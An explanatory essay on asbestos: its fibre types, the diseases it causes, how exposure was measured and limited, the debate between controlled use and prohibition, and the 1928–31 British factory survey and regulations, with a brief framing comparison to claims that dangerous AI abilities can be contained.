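# Asbestos exposure limits, the medical belief in controlled use, and claims that dangerous AI can be contained

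## Asbestos, the diseases it causes and how exposure is measured

Asbestos is the commercial name for a group of minerals that split into fine, strong fibres and do not burn. Manufacturers put it into thousands of products during the twentieth century, and many people who breathed its dust later developed asbestosis (scarring of the lung), lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. For most of that century, doctors, industrial hygienists and regulators held that asbestos was safe to use if employers kept the dust below a set limit, a policy known as controlled use. The European Union and many other governments have since prohibited the mining, sale and new use of asbestos. There is now a similar argument about artificial intelligence. Developers promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, and critics doubt that anyone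 can contain such abilities.

### The mineral and its fibres

Asbestos is the name for six silicate minerals, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, lists in the title of *Asbestos (Chrysotile, Amosite, Crocidolite, Tremolite, Actinolite and Anthophyllite)* (2012). Silicates are built from units of silicon and oxygen. These units form sheets in chrysotile (white asbestos) and double chains in the other five minerals, which are called amphiboles. The commercially important amphiboles were crocidolite (blue asbestos) and amosite (brown asbestos).

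Chrysotile fibres are curly and lie in intertwined bundles, while amphibole fibres are straight and needle-like, according to *Asbestos*, an entry in the workplace hazard database Haz-Map. *Asbestos Fibers and Other Elongate Mineral Particles* (2011), a review from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), reports that chrysotile made up more than 90% of all the asbestos ever mined. IARC's *About Asbestos* states that it is the only kind companies still mine commercially.

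Buyers valued asbestos because it is strong, flexible enough to weave, a good insulator against heat and electricity, and resistant to chemical and biological decay. Long fibres went into textiles and electrical insulation, medium ones into cement pipes, cement sheets and brake linings, and short ones into floor tiles and roofing felt. At its peak, asbestos had more than 3,000 applications, according to IARC. World production reached 5.09 million tonnes in 1975, and a few years later asbestos cement accounted for about two thirds of consumption.

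The durability that made asbestos useful is also a problem inside the body. Some inhaled fibres settle in the lung, depending largely on their size and shape. *Relevance to Public Health*, a chapter from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, explains that the mucus lining the airways carries some of these fibres out and cells called macrophages remove others, but a portion stays. Chrysotile stays in the lung for less time than the amphiboles do. NIOSH points out that a pathologist who finds no fibres with the typical iron-rich coating therefore cannot rule out past exposure to chrysotile. Whether quicker clearance also makes chrysotile less dangerous is much disputed.

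### The diseases

Asbestosis is a scarring of the lung tissue that makes breathing harder and can slowly kill. Its severity depends on the dose and on the time since exposure. NIOSH gives the usual latency, the time between first exposure and the appearance of disease, as one or two decades or more. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea*, found a much longer average of 45 to 46 years among 1,110 registered cases. The two figures probably describe different people. Heavily exposed workers tend to fall ill sooner, and a registry that collected its cases between 2009 and 2021 would have missed anyone who died decades earlier. In the United States, deaths also lagged behind asbestos use. Consumption peaked in 1973, but annual deaths from asbestosis rose almost twentyfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, and levelled off at nearly 1,500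 a year only after 2000.

Among people exposed to asbestos, smokers show more scarring than non-smokers. *Cigarette smoking decreases macrophage-dependent clearance* cites a US Navy surveillance programme in which 3.10% of about 32,000 smokers had definite abnormalities on chest X-rays, compared with 1.09% of about 13,000 non-smokers. The smoke itself may have caused some of the extra scarring.

Lung cancer is harder to attribute to asbestos. A working group of European pathologists concluded in *The role of pathologists in the diagnosis of occupational lung diseases* that no clinical sign, X-ray or tissue examination can distinguish asbestos-related cases from other lung cancers. Researchers can therefore detect the link only by comparing groups of people. The working group attributed around 4% of lung cancers to asbestos. Risk depends mainly on cumulative exposure and smoking, according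 to *Updated mortality study of a cohort of asbestos textile workers*. Among the Korean patients in *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*, the average latency was 40.1 years.

*Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pooled 17 studies. Compared with people exposed to neither, the odds of lung cancer were 1.70 times as high for people exposed to asbestos alone, 5.65 times as high for those who only smoked, and 8.70 times as high for those exposed to both. If the two risks added up, the combined figure would be 1.70 + 5.65 − 1, or 6.35. If they multiplied, it would be 1.70 × 5.65, or about 9.6. The observed figure lies between the two, closer to the multiplied figure.

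Other analyses disagree about whether asbestos and smoking multiply each other's effect on lung cancer risk. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes* pooled a large set of data and found that the joint effect in men was more than additive and fitted a multiplicative model well. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reviewed seven groups of exposed people and found no multiplicative interaction in any of the six where researchers had tested for one. The exact relationship probably matters less than what the pooled odds already show, which is that asbestos raises the risk of people who have never smoked and that smoking is the larger of the two causes. A doctor who sees lung cancer in an asbestos worker who smokes therefore has an obvious explanation other than asbestos.

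Mesothelioma is very rare in people without exposure to asbestos or a few similar mineral fibres, and it is almost always fatal. Klebe, Hocking and colleagues (2021), in *The Significance of Short Latency in Mesothelioma for Attribution of Causation*, put the median latency at around 40 years. They cite an Italian register of 2,644 cases with a median of 44.6 years and a range from 6 to 84. Few cases occur within ten years of first exposure; one Australian series had 2 in 1,968.

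Average latency depends partly on how long researchers have followed the people exposed. At Wittenoom, a crocidolite mine in Western Australia, the average time to diagnosis was 35.4 years at the end of 2008, and *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* notes that the figure must rise as the survivors age.

The standard model of mesothelioma makes time the main ingredient. Risk is proportional to the exposure multiplied by the time since it began, raised to a power of between 3 and 4:

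risk ∝ exposure × (years since first exposure)^k, with k between 3 and 4

Doubling the years since first exposure multiplies the risk of mesothelioma by between 8 and 16. In most cohorts with long follow-up, the risk keeps rising after exposure stops, and *Mortality from Pleural and Lung Cancer in Railway Maintenance Workers* reports no decline with time since the last exposure. Amphibole fibres are more potent than chrysotile. Smoking is an important factor in lung cancer, but it is not among the determinants of mesothelioma in the textile workers' study.

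### Counting the dust

The first asbestos exposure limits were based on a count of all dust particles in the air, whether or not they were asbestos. A hygienist used a device called an impinger to draw air through liquid, which trapped the dust, and then counted the particles in a sample of the liquid under a low-power microscope. The unit was millions of particles per cubic foot of air (mppcf). One mppcf is about 35 particles per millilitre.

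The count included rock fragments, cotton fluff and any other airborne dust as well as asbestos fibres. Technicians were also unlikely to see thin fibres at low magnification. So two workplaces with the same count could have very different amounts of asbestos in the air.

According to a 1979 manual from NIOSH, the Asbestosis Research Council in Britain first used the replacement, the membrane filter method, and the US Public Health Service adapted it for its surveys of the industry, which began in 1964. A pump pulls air through a fine filter. A laboratory technician then cuts out a piece of the filter, makes it transparent on a slide and examines it at about 400 times magnification under a phase-contrast microscope, a light microscope that makes nearly invisible objects stand out. The result is a concentration in fibres per millilitre (f/ml), which equals fibres per cubic centimetre (f/cc).

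*Asbestos in Focus* (Rutkowski, 2016) describes the counting rules that American laboratories follow. A fibre counts if it is at least 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and at least three times as long as it is wide. A bundle of fibrils counts as one fibre. The technician examines at least 20 small circular fields and stops at 100 fibres or 100 fields, whichever comes first.

This was a large improvement, but the count is still only an index of what a worker breathes. It leaves out every fibre shorter than 5 micrometres, and the thinnest fibres whatever their length. ASTM (2020), the standards organisation, notes in its version of the method that the light microscope shows fibres down to about 0.2 micrometres in diameter, while the finest asbestos fibres measure about 0.02. The technician also cannot tell asbestos from other fibres of the same shape, so in some workplaces the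 count is too high.

Electron microscopes solve much of the problem with light microscopes, but they cost more. The cancer risk estimates behind modern limits are also based on light-microscope counts, and NIOSH warns that changing the method would mean reworking those estimates.

The technicians who count the fibres are another source of error. Martin Harper, a NIOSH scientist whom Rutkowski interviewed, said that most technicians see amphiboles well but can have trouble with thin chrysotile, and that the time they spend searching matters more than their eyesight. In the 1979 manual's example, where the air holds 1 f/ml on average and each technician counts 100 fibres, chance alone will make one pair of counts in twenty differ by more than 0.32 f/ml. Lack of training causes larger errors. In a British trial that NIOSH summarises, novices who had only the published instructions reported about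 a quarter of the standard laboratory's count on a reference sample of chrysotile and about half on industrial samples, low enough that a factory at twice the legal limit could have passed.

The change of unit also made older records hard to compare with newer ones. In *Updates on exposure estimation for the Québec cohort of chrysotile miners*, Case, Korchevskiy and Korchevskiy (2025) examined 621 pairs of side-by-side measurements that hygienists had taken with both methods in the Quebec mines and mills. The impinger reading explained only 21% of the variation in the fibre count (both on a logarithmic scale). Earlier analysts had assumed 3 f/ml for each mppcf, but the two equations that Case and colleagues fitted give about 6 and about 10 f/ml at a reading of 1 mppcf. The average miner's estimated cumulative exposure (concentration multiplied by years of exposure) is 528.5 or 979 fibre-years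 per millilitre, depending on the equation. Case and colleagues argue for a safe threshold, and two of them list a consultancy as their affiliation, but the scatter in their paired measurements makes it hard to derive precise doses from old dust records.

### From a concentration to a dose

The best-known limits come from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which despite its name is a private professional association. Its threshold limit value (TLV) is the concentration of a substance in air that the association judges nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. "Nearly all" means that some workers may be harmed even when the limit is met. A TLV has legal force only where a government adopts it.

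It also depends on how exposure is measured. When the ACGIH expressed its asbestos TLV in fibres, it specified the membrane filter, the magnification and the minimum fibre length, as the Joint AIHA-ACGIH Aerosol Hazards Evaluation Committee's *Recommended Procedures for Sampling and Counting Asbestos Fibers* records.

These limits usually apply to the average over an eight-hour shift. One hour at 16 f/ml followed by seven hours in clean air averages 2 f/ml, which complies with a limit of 2 f/ml unless a separate limit applies to short peaks. IARC cites German measurements of 400 f/ml during asbestos spraying. At that concentration, a worker without a respirator gets as much exposure in under two and a half minutes as in a full shift at 2 f/ml.

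Epidemiologists are more interested in the total over a working life. They calculate cumulative exposure by multiplying the average concentration by the years of exposure:

cumulative exposure (fibre-years per ml) = concentration (f/ml) × duration (years)

Fifty years at 2 f/ml and five years at 20 f/ml both give a cumulative exposure of 100 fibre-years per ml. Cumulative exposure is a fairly good measure for lung cancer, but for mesothelioma it leaves out an important factor, which is when the exposure happened. If two people have the same short, heavy exposure, one at age 20 and the other at 45, their cumulative exposures are equal at age 70, but 50 years have passed for one and 25 for the other. If mesothelioma risk rises with time since exposure to the power of 3.5, the person exposed at 20 has about eleven times the other's risk.

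Even a low concentration can mean inhaling many fibres. A worker breathes about 10 cubic metres of air in a shift, or 10 million millilitres. At 2 f/ml, that air contains about 20 million countable fibres, plus those too short or too thin to count. Not all of them stay in the lungs. According to IARC, typical outdoor air holds about 10 fibres per cubic metre in the countryside and about 100 in a city, so the same volume of city air would contain about 1,000.

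### An outline of the story

The main turning points, as IARC, NIOSH and the Joint AIHA-ACGIH Aerosol Hazards Evaluation Committee date them:

- About 1880: large-scale mining of chrysotile begins in Quebec.
- 1935: doctors publish the first reports of lung cancer in workers with asbestosis.
- 1955: a British researcher shows an excess of lung cancer among asbestos textile workers.
- 1960: doctors in South Africa connect mesothelioma with asbestos.
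- 1972: NIOSH recommends its first exposure limit.
- 1974: the ACGIH's limit counts fibres, not all dust.
- 1975: world production peaks.
- 1976: NIOSH recommends a far lower limit and holds that only a ban can ensure protection against cancer.
- 2005: a ban on asbestos products takes effect throughout the European Union.

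## The case for controlled use and the case for prohibition

In 1976 NIOSH held that only a ban could ensure protection against the cancers that asbestos causes. Ten years later the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards, adopted a treaty that allowed the continued use of most kinds of asbestos under controls. The two positions differ on what a small dose of asbestos does to the body and on how far anyone can rely on employers, builders and inspectors to keep the dose small.

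### What controlled use required

The fullest official version of controlled use is the Asbestos Convention, No. 162, which the ILO adopted (1986). A country that ratifies it must pass laws to prevent or control exposure to asbestos at work, set an exposure limit, revise the limit as knowledge advances, and enforce the rules with inspections and penalties. Employers must keep the dust below the limit and reduce it further "to as low a level as is reasonably practicable". They may provide respirators only to supplement engineering controls.

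Employers also have to measure the dust where workers' health requires it, keep the results and let workers see them. Workers who are or have been exposed receive free medical examinations. Nobody may take contaminated work clothes home. Suppliers must label their products in language that workers and users can easily understand. Only contractors the authorities recognise as qualified may remove crumbling insulation.

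The Convention prohibits crocidolite and the spraying of any asbestos, but national authorities can grant exceptions to both rules. For other types and uses of asbestos, including amosite, governments must require substitutes or impose a ban only where workers' health makes it necessary and the change is technically practicable. A companion ILO Recommendation adds that governments should base these decisions on a scientific assessment of the danger.

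The treaty gives no figure for the exposure limit, so each country chooses its own. It covers people exposed at work, which leaves out a householder who drills into an asbestos cement ceiling. Employers also have a duty to go below the limit. Doing so would not benefit workers' health if the limit marked a harmless dose, so the drafters probably did not think of it as one.

### The case for controlled use

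Defenders of controlled use argue that because the risk of asbestos disease depends on dose, a government can prevent most of the disease by removing most of the dust, and still keep a useful material. The 1930 British survey of asbestos factories found more lung scarring among workers with longer and dustier jobs, and the risk of lung cancer also rises with cumulative exposure.

The industry's main international body, the International Chrysotile Association (2013), made this case in a letter to a policy institute in Pakistan after a parliamentary committee there had recommended a ban. The association traces its mandate to promote "safe and responsible use" to Convention 162. It enclosed with the letter a review by the toxicologist David Bernstein and seven colleagues. They accept that heavy and prolonged exposure to chrysotile can cause lung cancer, but conclude that low exposures carry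 no detectable risk and that even a high exposure may carry little risk if it is short.

Much of the argument depends on the type of fibre. According to Bernstein and his colleagues, the acid inside the lung's macrophages breaks long chrysotile fibres into short pieces, while amphibole fibres survive and cause inflammation and scarring. In an experiment that the association also enclosed, rats breathed Brazilian chrysotile for six hours a day, five days a week, over 13 weeks. The group exposed to 536 countable fibres per millilitre, more than 5,000 times the American TLV of 0.1 f/ml, developed no scarring, and a group exposed to 1,429 developed a little. A Brazilian mining company paid for the study. The researchers followed the rats for only 92 days after exposure ended, which is long enough to look for early scarring but a short time in which to look for cancer.

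Like the industry, the British government's *Asbestos: toxicological overview* describes chrysotile as generally less potent than the amphiboles. IERF (2026), a research foundation, goes further in a submission to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It argues that the agency has judged chrysotile by the health of people who breathed amphiboles or a mixture of both fibre types, and that no evidence shows an unreasonable risk from chrysotile under controlled use.

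A related argument is that current patients are ill because of past working conditions. The association's letter included a November 2010 statement in which six scientists blamed the heavy toll of disease on past carelessness and on amphiboles, which some factories used until the mid-1990s. They expected mesothelioma to remain common in those industries for another two or three decades, whatever employers did in the meantime. This is sound as far as it goes. Median latency is around 40 years, so a mesothelioma diagnosed in 2026 will typically result from dust inhaled in the 1980s and is weak evidence about conditions in a well-run factory today.

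But the same delay means that defenders of controlled use can't cite low cancer rates among people who started work recently. They can cite falls in asbestosis as dust levels came down, because heavily exposed workers develop it sooner than mesothelioma. National death rates are a poor test of whether lower dust levels reduced asbestosis, because American deaths from the disease kept rising for more than 20 years after asbestos consumption peaked. A better test is to compare groups of workers who started in different periods and were followed for equally long. If the later groups had less asbestosis, that would show that cleaner air prevents scarring, but not whether it prevents cancer.

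Defenders also distinguish between products. Loose insulation sheds fibres easily, whereas cement sheets and pipes hold them in a hard matrix. The association describes chrysotile cement as dense, durable and cheap, and says that simple precautions make it safe for workers and the public. On this view, the industry has already given up the dangerous uses, and a general prohibition would ban the remaining ones because of harm the others caused.

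Asbestos also protected against fire, which was its strongest benefit. That protection could save lives in ships, theatres and factories, and a fair account has to weigh those lives against the deaths from dust. But fire protection often meant sprayed coatings and loose insulation, which are among the dustiest uses. This is presumably why Convention 162 prohibits spraying. The association did not mention fire in its letter to Pakistan, and the fire-protection argument suited mid-twentieth-century uses better than it suits modern roofing sheets.

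The association argues that replacement fibres are less durable and more expensive, that no one regulates them, and that their risks are unknown. It wants their makers to meet the standard of proof applied to chrysotile. It also cites a 1991 US appeals court ruling that threw out the EPA's attempt to ban most asbestos products, partly because the agency had not weighed the harm that substitutes might do. The association presents the ruling as a complete defeat for the ban, while IERF says it sent the matter back to the agency for more evidence. Either way, the judges ruled on whether the EPA had justified its rule under American law, not on whether chrysotile is safe.

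### The case for prohibition

The World Health Organization (WHO) currently holds that all forms of asbestos, including chrysotile, cause cancer, and that the most efficient way to prevent asbestos-related diseases is to stop using all of them (*Asbestos*, 2024). WHO and the International Labour Organization estimate that exposure to asbestos at work caused more than 200,000 deaths in 2016, over 70% of all deaths from work-related cancer.

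IARC likewise classifies every form of asbestos as a known human carcinogen. This means that every form can cause cancer, but it doesn't specify how many cancers a given dose will cause. The classification alone is therefore not enough to justify prohibition, and someone can accept it and still favour controlled use, as Bernstein and his colleagues come close to doing.

Another argument for prohibition is that nobody has shown a safe level of exposure. The Collegium Ramazzini (2010), an international academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health, holds that no exposure to asbestos is without risk. It called for a worldwide ban in 1999, and it attributes many countries' exemption for chrysotile to the industry's influence, saying the exemption has "no basis in medical science". That claim is too strong if it means that chrysotile and the amphiboles do not differ, but it is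 easier to defend if it means that the difference does not make chrysotile safe. WHO's *Chrysotile Asbestos* (2014) answers common questions about chrysotile and summarises the organisation's evaluations of it.

Quick clearance from the lung may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Arthur Frank, a public health scientist who has testified in hundreds of asbestos lawsuits, pointed out in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* that a fibre that has left the lung may still be in the body. This matters for mesothelioma, which starts outside the lung.

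The argument about a product's whole life does not depend on whether a safe level of exposure exists. A mine or a cement factory is one site with one employer, and an inspector can visit it, but its products go to thousands of building sites, where people saw, drill, repair and finally demolish them over several decades. WHO lists trimming and fitting, maintenance, demolition and damage from natural disasters among the ways fibres escape. A carpenter renovating a house in 2050 may not know that a sheet contains asbestos, and the company that promised careful handling may no longer exist. Hard cement helps while a sheet stays whole, but someone will eventually cut or break most sheets.

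Jukka Takala, who directed the ILO's work on safety, told O'Neill in an interview in *ILO Global asbestos campaign* that an efficient mine could produce 200,000 tons of asbestos a year with fewer than 1,000 workers. He cited an estimate that every 170 tons leads to one mesothelioma and two lung cancers. By that estimate, the asbestos one miner produces in a year eventually causes more than three cancers among the people who use it. World output at the time, about 2 million tons a year, would lead to roughly 35,000 cancers.

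One weakness of Takala's ratio is that it has to be estimated from past use, which included amphiboles, spraying and factories with little dust control. Applying it to present output assumes that a ton of chrysotile in cement does as much harm as an average ton did then, which defenders of controlled use dispute. The figures do show that most of the exposed people are not at the mine.

Latency also strengthens the case for prohibition. When a control on an ordinary hazard fails, injuries follow quickly and someone fixes the fault. If the controls on asbestos fail this year, most of the resulting mesotheliomas will appear in the 2050s and 2060s, after decades of further exposure under the same faulty system. Medical examinations cannot give an early enough warning. Hygienists can detect a failure the same day by measuring the air, which works in a factory with regular sampling and a limit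 that protects people. But nobody measures the carpenter's air, and the method fails everywhere if the limit is too high.

Controlled use is harder to achieve in poorer countries. The Joint Policy Committee of the Societies of Epidemiology (2012) warned that asbestos use was growing in countries with little awareness of the danger and with safety rules that were "weak to non-existent". It expected those countries to repeat the epidemic that richer ones were already going through. Defenders can answer that this is an argument for better inspection. Takala responded that the ILO has no international inspectorate, so it depends on national enforcement, and he considered the inspection systems of many developing countries poor.

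The *Chrysotile Asbestos Fact Sheet* from Australia's Asbestos and Silica Safety and Eradication Agency presents controlled use as unworkable, and a 2025 edition states that safe and effective alternatives now exist for every product that used to contain chrysotile. WHO is more careful, finding that many replacement fibres pose a relatively low hazard but some pose a high one, and that many products need no fibre at all. The industry was therefore right to ask for evidence about substitutes, since the hazard depends on which one a manufacturer chooses. But a country can prohibit asbestos without allowing the hazardous substitutes.

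### From Convention 162 to the resolution of 2006

The ILO changed its position in June 2006, when its annual conference resolved that the most effective ways to protect workers were to eliminate future use of asbestos and properly manage the asbestos already in place. The resolution, which O'Neill reprints in full, also states that no one should use Convention 162 to justify or endorse continued use, which was a direct answer to the industry.

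The same resolution asks the ILO to keep encouraging countries to ratify Convention 162. A country that stops using asbestos still has millions of tonnes of it in roofs, pipes and ships, and repairing or demolishing these safely requires air sampling, protective clothing and trained contractors. The conference wanted to keep the Convention's safety rules for that work and to stop companies from citing them as permission to sell more asbestos.

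Supporters of prohibition also rely on control, at least for removal, which could not be done safely if control never worked. But removal contractors know the asbestos is there, train for the job and finish it, whereas new asbestos products add to the places where someone will eventually have to remove it.

The industry did not accept that the resolution had changed anything. In a 2013 letter, seven years after the resolution, the International Chrysotile Association still named Convention 162 as the source of its mandate and did not mention the resolution in the body of the letter.

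### How far there was a consensus

By the mid-1980s controlled use had wide institutional support. An ILO convention needs the votes of governments, employers and workers, so Convention 162 is good evidence that all three groups then accepted control as the normal policy. The hygienists of the ACGIH had published exposure limits for decades. Canada, a leading producer, wrote the safe-use principle into its minerals policy, on the condition that products should leave the market if the exposure they caused could not be controlled. According to the six scientists' statement, experts convened by WHO at Oxford in 1989 recommended an immediate prohibition of the amphiboles and a workplace limit of 1 f/ml for chrysotile.

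This agreement concerned what governments should do, and did not include a shared finding that a safe dose exists. NIOSH had already questioned whether any limit could prevent cancer. The campaign group IBAS (2016) lists an IARC evaluation of 1977 and a royal commission of 1984, both before Convention 162, among those that found no threshold below which everyone would be free of risk. IBAS takes a side in the dispute, but the dates show that experts were questioning safe doses while controlled use was still the standard policy.

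Unions were divided too. The Workers' Group at the ILO backed the 2006 resolution. IndustriALL's *ILO Workers' Group Takes Strong Stand on Asbestos Ban* (2006) reports that, at about the same time, the international federation that included miners' unions was opening talks with its mining members about how to implement Convention 162. Miners could lose their jobs under a ban, while continued use could expose builders to the dust. Some unions in producing countries went much further than the Convention. The International Alliance of Trade Union Organizations "Chrysotile" (2018) called chrysotile "an absolutely safe material" under standard procedures of controlled use.

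Support has since shrunk, as the meetings of the Rotterdam Convention show. Renner (2007) explains in *Chrysotile on Ice* that under this treaty, a country that exports a listed substance must make sure that the importing country has given its informed consent. Listing does not ban the substance. The treaty's expert committee has recommended listing chrysotile, but listing requires consensus. Governments failed to reach it at nine meetings between 2006 and 2023, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page. A tenth attempt failed in May 2025.

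*BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) records that the European Union and 33 countries spoke in favour of listing at that meeting. Seven countries opposed it or asked for a delay: Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India, Belarus, Laos and Zimbabwe. Iran supported listing in 2025, although the International Alliance of Trade Union Organizations "Chrysotile" had thanked it and nine other countries for blocking the listing in 2019. Brazil, which still mines chrysotile, also supported listing.

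The opponents' reasons were not very consistent with one another. Russia and Kyrgyzstan maintained that no evidence shows chrysotile to be harmful. The union alliance argued that workers know how to use it safely, and the Chrysotile Association, an industry group, made a narrower claim about high-density products. India, Belarus and Laos stressed their economies. The Russian position goes well beyond controlled use, since a harmless material would not need safety procedures, and it contradicts the review that the International Chrysotile Association sent to Pakistan.

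Opposing the listing is also hard to reconcile with controlled use. Convention 162 depends on labels, training and informed users, and the Rotterdam listing would give importing governments more information. At the 2025 meeting, Kazakhstan proposed that delegates drop any item left unresolved after three meetings. It said this would avoid deadlock and that countries could reintroduce a substance with updated data. According to Allan and colleagues, opponents replied that the rule would reward the countries blocking listings.

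The industry behind these statements has shrunk. Kazan-Allen writes in IBAS's *The Death Throes of the Asbestos Industry* that annual world production fell below a million tonnes in 2024, for the first time since 1950, and that only Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still mine asbestos. By her account, the International Chrysotile Association had 23 directors in 2013, but in 2025 the Quebec company register listed only a president and three administrators. India remains the largest market and imported almost 2 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025. IBAS's *Pro-Asbestos Lobbyists at UN Conference* lists a member of Moscow's Izmerov Research Institute of Occupational Health among the delegates, which suggests that some medical institutions still take part on the industry's side.

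### Three claims inside "safe use"

The phrase "safe use" combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that there is a safe dose, that the legal limit is set at that dose, and that people will keep to the limit. Evidence on whether a safe dose exists comes from biology and epidemiology. Whether the limit matches that dose depends on old dust measurements and the judgement of the committees that set limits. Whether people keep to the limit depends on money, inspectors and habits. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

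The two sides often talk past each other about the safe dose, because "no detectable risk" and "no known safe level" can both be true. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 workers would die of lung cancer anyway, and asbestos at the legal limit kills five more. Researchers studying 1,000 workers would then expect 55 deaths. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about seven in either direction, so they would probably report no detectable increase, even though asbestos had killed one worker in 200. Five extra mesotheliomas would be much easier to notice, since hardly anyone gets the disease without exposure. A study that finds no increase is therefore more reassuring if it was large, lasted long enough and looked for mesothelioma.

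Even if there were a threshold below which asbestos is harmless, a particular limit could still be above it. The documents that the International Chrysotile Association sent to Pakistan mention both the 1 f/ml that the Oxford group recommended and the American TLV of 0.1 f/ml, a tenfold difference. The ACGIH also promises to protect only nearly all workers. The claim that asbestos is safe below the limit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which limit and which workers.

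Whether employers keep to a limit is a separate question from whether the limit is safe. Even a perfectly chosen limit can fail if a foreman switches off a fan to save money or nobody samples the air on a small building site, and good compliance does not protect workers if the limit is too high. The Australian agency conflates the two questions when it argues that controlled use is not feasible because no safe level is known. An unknown threshold is a reason to doubt that control makes people safe, but it does not show that employers cannot meet a limit.

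Defenders of controlled use probably have a stronger case if they give up the claim that there is a safe dose and argue that the risk at the limit is small enough to accept for the benefits, as societies accept small risks from many other hazards at work. Supporters of prohibition then need more than the lack of a known threshold. They have to show that the remaining risk is too large, that people will often exceed the limit, or that substitutes provide the same benefits with less harm. The last of these has become easier to argue as alternatives have improved, which may explain why governments that once accepted controlled use later chose prohibition without any discovery about low doses.

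The dispute therefore depends on a few questions of fact. Did the people who set the limits have evidence that those limits would prevent cancer as well as scarring? Why did early studies show so little sign of the cancers? How large is the risk from a small dose, and how much smaller is it for chrysotile than for other types of asbestos? Did companies withhold findings that would have changed the judgement of doctors and regulators? Did workplaces, and later the users of the products, keep exposure as low as the rules required?

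## What the exposure limits were based on

The people who set the first asbestos limits were trying to prevent asbestosis, and they had no evidence that the limits would prevent cancer. They relied on medical examinations of factory workers and rough measurements of dust. In 1931, British officials used the air of a spinning room as their reference point. American hygienists chose 5 million particles per cubic foot (5 mppcf) and kept that figure until 1970.

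### The British survey of 1928 and 1929

In February 1928 a Glasgow health officer told the Home Office about an asbestos worker in hospital with scarred lungs and no tuberculosis. The factory inspectors knew of only two earlier deaths that experts had blamed on asbestos dust, and their own survey in 1910–11 had found no serious hazard. They chose Edward Merewether, who had become a medical inspector the year before, to find out whether the new case was a coincidence. Charles Price, an engineering inspector, later studied ways of removing the dust.

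Merewether estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain spent their working days in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. He examined 374 of them, took their work histories back to school age and had 133 X-rayed. He then excluded 11 whose earlier jobs, for example in quarries or coal mines, might have damaged their lungs. Of the other 363, 95 (26.2%) had definite fibrosis, and 21 more had early signs of it. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, showed that the rate rose steeply with length of service:

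| Years of asbestos work | Examined | With fibrosis | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The overall figure of 26% is higher than the true rate among people then at work because Merewether deliberately picked long-serving workers, who were scarce. In the factories for which he had staff numbers, 483 of 775 workers had been in the trade for less than five years and only 92 for ten or more. After adjusting for this, he estimated the rate at a little under one in eight overall, and a little under one in three among people with at least five years' service.

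A second bias had the opposite effect. All but one of the people Merewether examined were at work that day, so he missed those who had become too ill to continue. He knew this, and during the inquiry he heard of former asbestos workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints.

He based his dust target on the spinners, among whom he counted people who twisted, doubled and plaited yarn. They worked in less dust than most and fell ill later. Among people with 10 to 14 years' service, 2 of 30 spinners had fibrosis, compared with 22 of 45 in the dustier jobs of crushing, carding, weaving and mattress making. He concluded that factories would have to bring dust below the level these spinners had worked in, and that this would stop the disease from developing fully within an average working lifetime.

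Dust had to be below the level in spinning because spinning was not safe. Of the 11 spinners with 15 to 19 years' service, 4 had fibrosis, and so did 4 of the 6 who had stayed for 20 years or more. These numbers are very small. Even the 2 in 30 among people with shorter service is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%. Merewether could not have worked out from these numbers how far below the spinning level the dust would need to be, and he did not suggest a figure.

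Merewether's dust measurements would not have given him an exposure limit either. He had about 50 samples, taken at the height of workers' faces, and he reported each process only as a multiple of the spinning level. Carding came out at 1.17, mattress making at 1.83, dry cloth weaving at 1.95, and opening and handling fibre at 2.34. The highest reading, 6.84, came from a chamber where workers filled sacks by hand. Spinning frames often stood in the same room as dustier machines, so Merewether thought the spinning level was probably too high.

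These figures help to explain why he was optimistic. Most of the dustier jobs had no more than about twice as much dust as spinning, yet after 10 to 14 years' service, workers in those jobs had seven times the spinners' rate of fibrosis. A modest reduction in dust seemed to bring a large benefit. But the gap narrowed with longer service. At 15 to 19 years the rates were 57% in the dustier jobs and 36% in spinning, and at 20 years or more they were 85% and 67%. Lower dust seems to have delayed fibrosis more than it prevented it, although the groups are too small to be sure.

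Merewether and Price thought that general fibrosis developed only after a person had inhaled a minimum quantity of dust. They called this a hypothesis, and the evidence for it was thin. They cited a South African mill worker who had spent 12 months in very heavy dust and a spinner who had worked for 15 months, both of whom died of tuberculosis. The mill worker's lungs had moderate scarring and the spinner's had very little. These cases were consistent with a minimum quantity, but also with scarring that increased steadily with dose, with no minimum.

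If the disease requires a minimum level of dust, clean enough air prevents it, but if lower dust only slows it down, some workers will develop it after they retire, when factory surveys will miss them. Merewether and Price expected prevention. They predicted a great fall in fibrosis within about a decade and, as dust control improved, "the almost total disappearance of the disease". They considered statistics from regular medical examinations the only reliable test of success.

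### The regulations of 1931

An Act of 1901 allowed the Home Secretary to regulate dangerous trades but gave employers and other affected people the right to object. Officials therefore tried to reach agreement before issuing rules. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, uses government, company and union records to reconstruct the negotiations over asbestos.

The inspectors first consulted the chairman of Turner Brothers Asbestos, a leading manufacturer, and then met seven representatives of asbestos firms in July 1930. A sub-committee of two engineering inspectors and three company representatives spent the rest of the year testing ventilation and visiting factories. To decide which processes needed controls, it used a "dust datum", which was the conditions in flyer spinning, a way of spinning yarn, in a generally good room without exhaust ventilation. Any dustier process needed preventive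 measures.

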